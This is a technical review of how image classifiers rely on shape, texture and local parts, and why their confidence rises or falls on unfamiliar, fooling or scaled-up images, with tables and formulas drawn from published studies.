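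Geirhos and colleagues did not treat CNNs' poor results on silhouettes and edge drawings as decisive evidence that the networks needed texture. Such images differ from photographs in many ways at once, and CNNs tend to do badly on any large change in image statistics. The researchers therefore wanted images that still looked roughly like photographs but whose shape and texture matched different categories.

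The test images were made by style transfer, which combines the content of one image with the style of another. The method adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step to bring its CNN features closer to those of the content image, and the correlations between its feature maps closer to those of the style image. The correlations don't include position, so they carry over the wrinkles of elephant skin but not the outline of the elephant. One of the resulting images was a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for this image, and none of its top three labels was a kind of cat.

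The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw the pictures briefly and clicked on one of sixteen category icons. The researchers mapped the networks' thousand ImageNet classes to the same sixteen categories.

An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the category of the content image, and as a texture decision if it names the category of the style image. Any other answer drops out. The shape bias is then

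$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet. When the researchers told other participants to ignore the shape and pick the texture, they still showed a substantial shape bias.

Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture, so the score can depend on a minority of the images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, ran many ImageNet-trained CNNs on the same pictures. When the networks could choose from all thousand labels, they named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time, on average. When they could choose only from preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages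 would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the preselected classes, although the networks and pictures were the same.

### Training on stylized images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training images were the cause, so they built Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet image once in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. The brushwork is unrelated to the label, so a network can't use it to classify the image, but the large contours mostly remain.

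An ordinary ResNet-50 placed the correct label among its top five for 16.4% of the stylized images, compared with 92.9% of normal ones. After training on stylized images, it reached 79.0% on them and its shape bias in the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%, which shows that the architecture can use shape.

The stylized network also reached 82.6% on normal photographs, which the researchers present as a sign that shape-based features generalize well. However, they started from weights already trained on ImageNet, according to their appendix, so the network had already learned from photographs.

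A stronger shape bias did not reliably make the network more robust. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, the average error score was 76.7 for the ordinary network, 77.3 for the one trained only on stylized images, and 69.3 for the one trained on both ordinary and stylized images. If shape bias alone made a network robust, training only on stylized images should also have lowered the error. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the combined training set was more varied.

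### Networks that see only small patches

The idea that classifying ImageNet images doesn't require global shape came partly from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting networks, called BagNets, use a linear classifier to compute a score for every class from each patch, then average these scores over the image. Because the average ignores how the patches are arranged, a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

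A BagNet using 33-pixel patches had the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, a BagNet using 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% on ImageNet, but the same design reached only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet after training on stylized images.

The patches that gave the strongest evidence for a class show why this strategy works on photographs and may fail elsewhere. The BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. They often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. A field guide drawing of a tench has no fingers in it, so a network that relies on them may not recognize the fish.

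A BagNet can only use small patches, so its accuracy shows that small patches are enough, but not that ordinary networks rely on them. To test whether they do, Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 patches of 8 by 8 pixels that a BagNet ranked as most important, about 13% of the image. ResNet-50's average probability for its original label then fell to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the BagNet. When the patches were instead chosen by four standard methods based on ResNet-50 itself, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55. ResNet-50 therefore depends heavily on evidence that a BagNet can also find.

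Standard convolutional networks behave only partly like BagNets, which add up evidence from small image patches. Brendel and Bethge covered parts of an image one at a time and then together, and checked whether the separate effects added up to the combined effect, as they would in a BagNet. For VGG-16 they nearly did once the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts to a greater extent. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4% on images with scrambled global structure, but the scrambling algorithm doesn't work for ResNets.

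Brendel and Bethge concluded that networks trained on photographs will inevitably fail on cartoon-like images, which lack the local features the networks have learned. Their examples of such features are cat fur, which is a texture, and cat eyes, which are a local shape.

### Objections to forcing a choice

Burgert and colleagues object that a network's choice between two conflicting cues needn't reveal which one it depends on in normal images. A cue can win because it is more conspicuous. They also found three problems in how Geirhos and colleagues set up the contest:

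- The style images contribute more than texture. In a boat combined with a "chair" texture, contours of chairs are still visible, along with their colours.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A CNN pools evidence from all positions, so the texture has more of the image in its favour.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

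One of the original control experiments supports the point about backgrounds. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because texture and shape were less clearly distinct.

Kim and colleagues add that people often can't recognize the cues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their participants' agreement with one another was 0.73 for the shapes in the cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. Networks that did well on the stylized shapes of a class also tended to do well on edge drawings of it, but not on silhouettes. The "shape" that style transfer preserves therefore seems to consist largely of local edges.

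### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from normal photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of sixteen categories, most chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. Shuffling tiles removed global or local shape, and converting the image to grey removed colour. A bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar, smoothed surfaces while keeping strong edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names.

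The table gives each model's remaining accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on unaltered images. The standard ResNet-50 had only basic training, with random crops and mirror images. The modern version has the same architecture but trained for longer on more heavily altered images. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN, and ViT and CLIP ViT are transformers.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
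|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture and almost three quarters when shuffling small tiles removed local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50s also provide evidence against blaming the architecture, because changing the training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after local shuffling. But EfficientNet, also a CNN with an elaborate training procedure, did as badly as the standard ResNet-50.

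The table's comparison between shape and texture is uneven, because the methods removed most of the shape but only about half of the texture. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with measures of fine detail and edge structure, on which an unaltered image scores 1. With nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18. This imbalance must account for some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

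Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew only these edges onto the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone lowered the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.54, while shuffling lowered it to 0.07. The lines therefore accounted for roughly half of this network's drop, but for much less of ConvNeXtV2's. The modern networks may also have had an advantage, because some trained on images with missing or pasted rectangles, which resemble shuffled tiles.

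Reducing texture lowered accuracy more when the researchers tested all thousand ImageNet classes than when they tested sixteen broad categories. Fine distinctions probably depend more on texture, as when telling dog breeds apart by their coats. Even so, the networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy with texture reduced, compared with 24% after local shuffling, and local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. The exceptions, such as corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, are mostly things that people would also recognize by a repeating pattern.

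Kim and colleagues tried a third approach, which is to show each cue separately. They collected 6,000 images from ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and processed them so that only that cue remained. They then looked at where the correct label ranked among all the network's labels. If the label for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, the sensitivity to a cue is

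$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label counts as 1 if ranked first and a half if ranked second. The texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For a ResNet-50 it was 0.49, almost exactly balanced, whereas the cue-conflict images gave 0.77 for the same network. The balance may partly reflect the design, because Kim and colleagues selected categories whose cues both people and networks could recognize. The result shows that the network can use shape when nothing competes with it, but not which cue it would follow in a picture that contains both.

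### Medical and satellite images

The useful cues also depend on the field. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five of aerial and satellite images, and applied the same tests. Removing colour hurt the medical networks most, except on chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. This makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions, where colour helps with diagnosis. The aerial and satellite networks depended more on texture than those in the other fields, presumably because farmland and housing estates look like repeating patterns from above.

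These networks had been trained on the kinds of image they were tested on, so the results are about which cues are useful in each field. A network trained on photographs won't necessarily pick up the colour cues that matter in a tissue sample. When the researchers started from ImageNet weights and continued training on satellite images, the networks became somewhat more dependent on shape and up to 20% less sensitive to losing texture or colour. So what the networks learned from photographs partly survived further training. It should matter more when there is no further training, as when someone uses an ImageNet network unchanged to compare micrographs.

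### Which parts of the texture-bias argument survive

The argument from texture bias to poor results on drawings has five steps, which hold up to different degrees:

1. Small patches contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs. The BagNets establish this, and none of the later experiments contradicts it.
2. Ordinary CNNs therefore learn to use small patches and largely neglect global shape. This mostly survives for the older networks. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after Burgert and colleagues broke up the outlines with large tiles. But people kept 97%, so these photographs don't require global shape from anyone.
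3. What the networks take from the patches is texture. This is the weakest step. Beaks, eyes and fingers are small parts with a definite form, and destroying such parts did far more harm than smoothing surfaces, even allowing for the uneven methods.
4. The tendency comes from the training and not from the convolutional architecture. Geirhos and colleagues already believed this in 2018, and the two ResNet-50s in the suppression experiment support it. The title of the 2025 paper makes the disagreement look bigger than it is on this point.
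5. Drawings lack the patterns that the networks rely on, so the networks fail on them. This can be true whether the missing patterns are textures or local shapes.

The tile experiment and the BagNet results can be reconciled. A patch 33 pixels wide fits entirely inside a 37-pixel tile in only about 2% of positions, so shuffling small tiles would cut through nearly every patch a 33-pixel BagNet uses. A network that only counts small parts would therefore also fail this test. "Local shape" is compatible with Brendel and Bethge's account of networks that add up local evidence, and Burgert and colleagues mainly correct the description of that evidence as texture.

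### Accuracy on sketches and renditions

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R test these accounts on pictures that people drew, painted or sewed. The table shows the percentage of correct first guesses. The AlexNet results come from *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), which introduces a way to alter training images with randomly weighted filters. The ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 results come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The last three rows repeat Olson and colleagues' 2025 results for linear probes on the original features.

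| Network and training | Year | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, photographs | 2020 | 10.3 | – |
| AlexNet, Stylized-ImageNet | 2020 | 17.6 | – |
| AlexNet, random filters | 2020 | 18.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 2020 | – | 36.1 |
| ResNet-50, with style transfer | 2020 | – | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, photographs | 2020 | – | 41.3 |
| ResNet, linear probe | 2025 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
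| CLIP, linear probe | 2025 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| DINOv2, linear probe | 2025 | 62.2 | 75.2 |

The older and newer rows are not directly comparable because the networks and test procedures differ. In the older rows, training on images with unreliable textures raises accuracy on sketches and renditions, as expected if the networks rely on texture. But the gains are small compared with the accuracy lost on these images. ResNet-50 classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes correctly, but its accuracy was 56 percentage points lower on renditions, and training with stylized images recovered about five of those points. The deeper ResNet-152 did as well on renditions without any stylized images.

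More direct attempts to discourage local cues had mixed results. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* describes an extra classifier that predicts the label from each single position in an early layer, while the main network learns to make it fail. According to the paper on random filters, this raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 12.0% to 13.1%. It helped more on PACS, a small dataset with seven classes in four styles. AlexNet trained on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS improved from 54.0% to 62.6% on its sketches. Training on several styles may partly explain the larger gain.

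The cue-conflict score also doesn't reliably predict these results. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny deliberate changes in the pixels, raised the cue-conflict shape preference more than methods designed to encourage reliance on shape did. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 31.4% of ImageNet-R's renditions right, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary one. Its accuracy dropped less from photographs to renditions because it was also much worse on photographs.

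Sketches are also a problem for the local-shape account. A sketch of a dog usually has eyes, ears and a muzzle, so a network that relied on the form of such parts should do fairly well, and 28.8% accuracy is poor. But it is far too high for a network that used only texture, since guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%. The network has probably learned what local shapes look like in photographs, where the edge of an ear is a boundary between two shaded areas. In a sketch, that edge is a dark line with white paper on both sides. Burgert and colleagues' filter keeps the shading around strong edges, so their experiment could not detect a dependence on that shading.

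CLIP fits the account better because its transformer version came closest to people with cues removed, and Olson and colleagues' CLIP features did far better on sketches than the ResNet's. But CLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger collections of web images, which may include drawings and paintings, so we can't tell how much of their scores is due to better use of shape and how much to training on similar pictures.

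## Signal strength and confidence on unfamiliar images

A network that fails to recognize a sketch can assign its wrong label low confidence or near certainty. There is good evidence for two general claims about unfamiliar images that seem to conflict. One is that networks assign high confidence to meaningless images, which follows from a theorem for a common type of network. The other is that their outputs approach a fixed, usually cautious default as images become less familiar. To reconcile these claims, we need to distinguish images that were optimized from images that were merely collected, and the length of a feature vector from the part of it that affects the next layer.

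### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that people can't recognize but that a network classifies with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step, the algorithm picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher.

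The researchers stored images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel has its own values, which start as random noise and change independently. In the indirect encoding, a small formula computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. They tested both encodings on AlexNet and LeNet, a small CNN trained on MNIST's handwritten digits.

With either encoding, LeNet classified half or more of the evolved images with 99.99% confidence by generation 200, although none looked like a digit. AlexNet was harder to fool when each pixel was evolved independently. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59%, though the search found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. With the indirect encoding, its median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural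 photographs.

The gap between 22% and 88% suggests that strangeness alone doesn't make AlexNet confident. The patterned images often contained something typical of the predicted class, such as orange shapes on blue for "starfish", red stitching on white for "baseball", or a grid of buttons for "remote control". When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often dropped a little, as expected if it adds up local evidence the way BagNets do.

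Nguyen and colleagues' explanation for the result is that a classifier only has to learn boundaries between the classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part occupied by photographs of starfish. An image deep inside that region gets a high probability even if it is far from any photograph.

Some fooling images also fooled other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for 64% of the images evolved on one of them, but both assigned that label at least 99% confidence for only 6%. About a fifth of the images evolved for GoogLeNet got the same top label from AlexNet. So the search exploits some patterns that different networks share and others specific to one network.

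Retraining helped AlexNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class and trained the network again. A new search for fooling images then reached a median confidence of only 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same indirect encoding into the fooling class, so it had probably learned to detect that encoding more than nonsense images in general. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining did not help LeNet.

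These experiments show that a search can find meaningless images that a network classifies with high confidence. They don't measure how confident a network will be on images that nobody optimized, such as an ordinary X-ray or painting.

### Why confidence grows when an input is scaled up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result. It covers networks built from convolutions or other linear layers, pooling, and ReLU, which zeroes negative values. Such a network divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region $l$, the same units stay on and the same units stay off, so the class scores are a linear function plus a constant:

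$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, the score of each class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is that class's row of $V^l$. The class $k^*$ whose score grows fastest pulls ahead of all the others, and its probability is

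$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} e^{\,\alpha (v_k - v_{k^*}) \cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

Each $(v_k - v_{k^*}) \cdot x$ is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1.

The proof has three conditions. First, no two classes can have identical rows in $V^l$, though identical rows would hardly ever occur in a trained network. Second, the direction must not produce an exact tie for the fastest growth, so the theorem holds for "almost any" direction. Third, the input must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

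*Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on how networks generalize beyond their data, lists normalization layers among the reasons some networks don't diverge, because these layers bound the activations. This is true of layer normalization, which rescales the activations by statistics of the current input. But batch normalization, which ResNet-50 uses, scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts once training is over, so it doesn't stop activations from growing. The same paper notes that softmax outputs can't diverge. They can still approach 1 for a single class, though, which makes the network overconfident on unfamiliar images.

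For each of four networks, Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest factor by which each image's pixel values had to be multiplied to raise the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar tiny photographs in a hundred classes) and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of the scaled images are not valid, because multiplying by 8.1, for example, pushes about 88% of the values in uniform noise above the maximum pixel value.

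They then repeated the experiment but cut values above the maximum back to it. The networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. At the larger factors, noise treated this way is mostly white, but it is still a valid image. So high confidence extends to valid images, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Not every classifier has this property. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute each score from the closeness of the input to stored training points:

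$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Far from all the training points, every term approaches zero, so all the scores do too, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The growing confidence of ReLU networks therefore comes from how they compute their scores, not from softmax alone.

### Average confidence on unfamiliar images

The same paper also measured confidence on unscaled images. The table shows the average probability of the top label for ordinary networks. The noise images are smoother than raw pixel noise. For the last column, the researchers changed each value in the noise by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible.

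| Training set | Its own test images | Other image datasets | Noise | Optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

These results support both general claims. Every network was less confident on average about every unfamiliar dataset than about its own test images. But the first three networks have only ten classes, so an even split would give each class 0.10, and a confidence of 0.7 or 0.8 is high for labels that are nearly all wrong. Optimization then removed the remaining uncertainty.

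Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including noise altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible. For the CIFAR-10 network, this training lowered confidence on the optimized noise from 1.00 to 0.11. Scaling up the input could still raise confidence to 99.9%, but the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76, so low confidence on noise evidently doesn't carry over to unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training images.

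### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues propose a more specific account of the hesitation. Suppose a network had to give the same answer to every image. The optimal constant solution is the answer that would minimize the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the $N$ training labels $y_i$:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For an ordinary classifier, the best guess without seeing the image is the list of class frequencies in the training set. If 70% of the training images belong to class one, the best guess gives that class a probability of 70%. For a network that predicts a number and minimizes the squared error, the best guess is the average training label. If the network also predicts its uncertainty, the best guess is the average label with a wide spread.

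The researchers hypothesized that a network's predictions move toward this constant as its inputs become less like the training data. To test this, they measured unfamiliarity with their out-of-distribution score, which uses a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from evaluation inputs. For images, the classifier is linear, uses features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and is trained on equal numbers of training and evaluation images. The score is the average probability it assigns to evaluation images being from the evaluation set.

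The score measures how easily one can tell two datasets apart, which may not match how hard the new one is for the network. Kang and colleagues point out that an evaluation set made only of training images with one particular feature would get a high score, although the network should do well on it. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't rank datasets that are all perfectly distinguishable from the training data.

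They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs with noise, blur and similar damage | Class |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | Class |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | Class |
| BREEDS living-17 | Same classes, different subclasses | Class |
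| BREEDS non-living-26 | Same classes, different subclasses | Class |
| Amazon reviews (text) | Reviews by other users | Class |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from patients in other countries | Number |
| UTKFace | Blurred faces | Number |

As the out-of-distribution score rose, predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution on average. The trend appeared with three loss functions, several CNNs and a transformer for text. The most telling evidence is that networks trained to predict their own uncertainty predicted a wider spread as inputs became stranger, which wouldn't happen if unfamiliar inputs simply made all outputs smaller.

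The evidence has gaps. In all eight cases the unfamiliar data has a correct answer, so the experiments reveal little about images that fit none of the network's classes, such as a chest X-ray given to an ImageNet network. Of the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only those the network got wrong, which may have favoured low-confidence predictions. An average can also approach the constant while the network still gives some images wrong labels with high confidence.

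*Exactness at Inference* suggests that a network that falls back on a constant output for unfamiliar images may be more dangerous than one whose output becomes absurd, because people are less likely to question a plausible number. For example, a network that returned the average age for every badly blurred face would seem to be working.

### Why the signal weakens

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift toward the constant to the network's biases. A layer multiplies its input features $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds biases $b$, which are the same for every image. If $W\phi$ is small, the result is mostly bias and hardly depends on the image. They checked this in a small network for MNIST, with digits rotated further and further, and in a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with increasing noise.

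They found that $\|W\phi\|^2$ shrank in the later layers as the rotation or noise increased, and that the loss became greater from layer to layer. To find out why, they identified the directions in feature space to which the weight matrix responds most strongly, collected in a matrix $V_{\text{top}}$, and calculated how much of the features lies along them:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|\phi^\top V_{\text{top}} V_{\text{top}}^\top\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2}$$

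Features of familiar images lay mostly along the directions the weights use, but the share along those directions also fell as the images became less familiar.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" also calculates what the network would predict if the signal at a late layer disappeared and only the biases remained. This output was close to the optimal constant solution. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and renditions. So did networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither.

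The length of the feature vector after multiplication by the weights, $\|W\phi\|$, can fall because $\phi$ gets shorter or because $\phi$ keeps its length but turns away from the directions that $W$ amplifies most. Researchers often describe this fall as a shrinking feature norm, which covers only the first case.

### An example with two features

A classifier small enough to calculate by hand shows the difference. It has two features, $u$ and $v$, and two classes, with the scores

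$$z_1 = 3u + \ln 0.7, \qquad z_2 = -3u + \ln 0.3$$

The second feature has no weight at all. The softmax formula gives class one the probability

$$p_1 = \frac{0.7\,e^{3u}}{0.7\,e^{3u} + 0.3\,e^{-3u}}$$

Suppose that 70% of the training images belong to class one. The table compares four feature vectors.

| Features $(u, v)$ | Feature norm | Probability of class one |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.999997 |
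| Unfamiliar: (0.1, 2) | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| No usable signal: (0, 2) | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Unfamiliar, times 100: (10, 200) | 200.25 | Almost exactly 1 |

The feature vectors of the familiar and unfamiliar images have nearly the same length, but almost all of the unfamiliar one lies along $v$, which $W$ maps to zero. As a result, $\|W\phi\|^2 = 18u^2$ falls from 72 to 0.18, and the overlap falls from 100% to 0.25%. The probability drops to 0.81, most of the way from certainty to the optimal constant solution, which is the base rate of 0.70. Kang and colleagues describe this behaviour, which occurs here with almost no change in the feature norm.

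Multiplying the unfamiliar features by 100 leaves their direction and the 0.25% overlap unchanged, but it raises $u$ from 0.1 to 10, and the classifier's confidence rises to nearly 100%. Hein and colleagues proved this behaviour for scaling the input rather than the features, but the features also grow in proportion to the input, apart from a constant, once the input has entered its final region.

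A small difference in the features can determine which class the classifier becomes certain of. If the unfamiliar features were (−0.1, 2), class one would have a probability of 0.56, but the same scaling would make the classifier certain of class two. For (0, 2), the two scores grow at the same rate, so scaling leaves the probability of class one at 0.70. This is one of the rare directions that the theorem excludes.

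An image can fool the classifier without extreme scaling. A search for high-confidence images changes the pixels to raise $u$, and at (2, 2) the classifier's confidence is already as high as for a familiar image. So the two claims are about different kinds of unfamiliar images. Images that people collect for other reasons tend to contain little of the signal that the weights respond to, which moves the prediction toward the default. Optimization and scaling have the opposite effect because they increase that signal.

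### The theorem on small outputs

Kang and colleagues also support their explanation with a theorem about a much simpler network than ResNet-50. This network has $L$ layers with ReLU but no biases, a single output for binary classification, and inputs of length at most 1. It is trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until it fits every training example. Earlier research had shown that training under these conditions favours small weights, and that the weight matrices of deep, wide networks come close to rank one. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input.

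The theorem states that each layer $j$ has a rank-one projection $A_j$ with the following property. If the projected features of unfamiliar inputs have an average length of at most $\epsilon$ at any layer, then the average size of the network's output is bounded, up to a constant factor, by

$$C_0 \left( \epsilon + C_2^{-1/L} \sqrt{\frac{L+1}{L}} \right)$$

where $C_0$ and $C_2$ are constants. A companion result gives a lower bound on the feature norm for familiar inputs. The idea is that unfamiliar features have to hit one narrow direction at every layer to produce a large output, and that nothing in training makes them do so.

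The bound is weaker than this idea. As the number of layers grows, the second term approaches 1 rather than 0, so even with $\epsilon = 0$ the formula doesn't force the output to vanish. An intermediate step of the proof contains a smaller term, $\sqrt{C^{2/L}(L+1)/L - 1}$ for a constant $C$, which does go to zero, so a sharper statement may be possible. The theorem also assumes that unfamiliar features miss the narrow direction, which is a bigger limitation. Kang and colleagues hypothesize this and support it with the falling overlap in the experiments.

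If the last layer has a bias, that bias sets the network's default answer. Training makes it proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary, so it reflects the class frequencies only if those examples have roughly the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

The theorem on small outputs is consistent with the result of Hein and colleagues because it limits the length of the inputs. The simplified network has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output, and confidence keeps growing as inputs get longer in almost any direction.

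### When the signal grows instead

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to their hypothesis. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The altered digits were less familiar than ordinary ones by the out-of-distribution score, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the optimal constant solution and the signal was larger at every layer. The researchers suggest that the attack aligns the features with the weights, as a search for fooling images also does.

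The other exception occurred without any optimization, in a network trained on UTKFace to predict people's ages. Its predictions moved toward the constant when the faces were blurred, but away from it when they contained impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Both the signal and the predicted ages increased with the noise. Kang and colleagues think the network may treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise added too much of a pattern the network had learned to detect, while blur removed it. A network's confidence would then depend less on how unfamiliar an image is than on whether it contains such patterns.

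Research on the feature norm itself has given mixed results. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) describes it as known that unseen images produce lower norms, because training forces the norm up for familiar ones, but adds that fooling images and adversarial attacks can activate the filters too. Two more recent papers support the general tendency:

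- *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a classifier with only two features, so that one can plot them directly. The unfamiliar data lay closer to zero than the familiar data, even with ordinary training.
- *DAVIS* (2026) reports the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations, averaged over whole test sets. In most feature dimensions, all three were higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

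The clearest evidence against a general rule comes from *Mahalanobis++*, in which Müller and Hein (2025) compared the feature norms of ImageNet photographs with those of NINCO's unseen-class photographs. In a range of networks, the norms for NINCO were often larger, whether or not the networks had first trained on other, larger datasets. But noise tended to have smaller norms than ImageNet photographs. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier finding of smaller norms mostly to simple networks that had trained for too long.

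They explain that some artificial images, such as plain black ones, have small norms because they vary little and so activate few units. The same reasoning may explain the large norms. A photograph of an animal outside ImageNet's classes, standing among leaves, can contain as much fur and foliage as any ImageNet photograph, or more, which adds to the length of the feature vector. Images of an unseen class in a familiar style would then have normal or large norms, and only images that lack the usual photographic patterns would have small ones. The norm also varies a lot among familiar images. In one transformer that Müller and Hein examined closely, it differed strongly between ImageNet classes and even within them, so a dataset's average norm may partly reflect which subjects it contains.

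A large norm on NINCO doesn't refute the mechanism that Kang and colleagues propose, because they measured the signal after multiplying it by the weights. In the two-feature example, the vector (0.2, 4) is twice as long as the familiar one, but class one gets a probability of only 0.89. To settle the question, someone would have to measure both the norm and the weighted signal on the same photographs of unseen classes.

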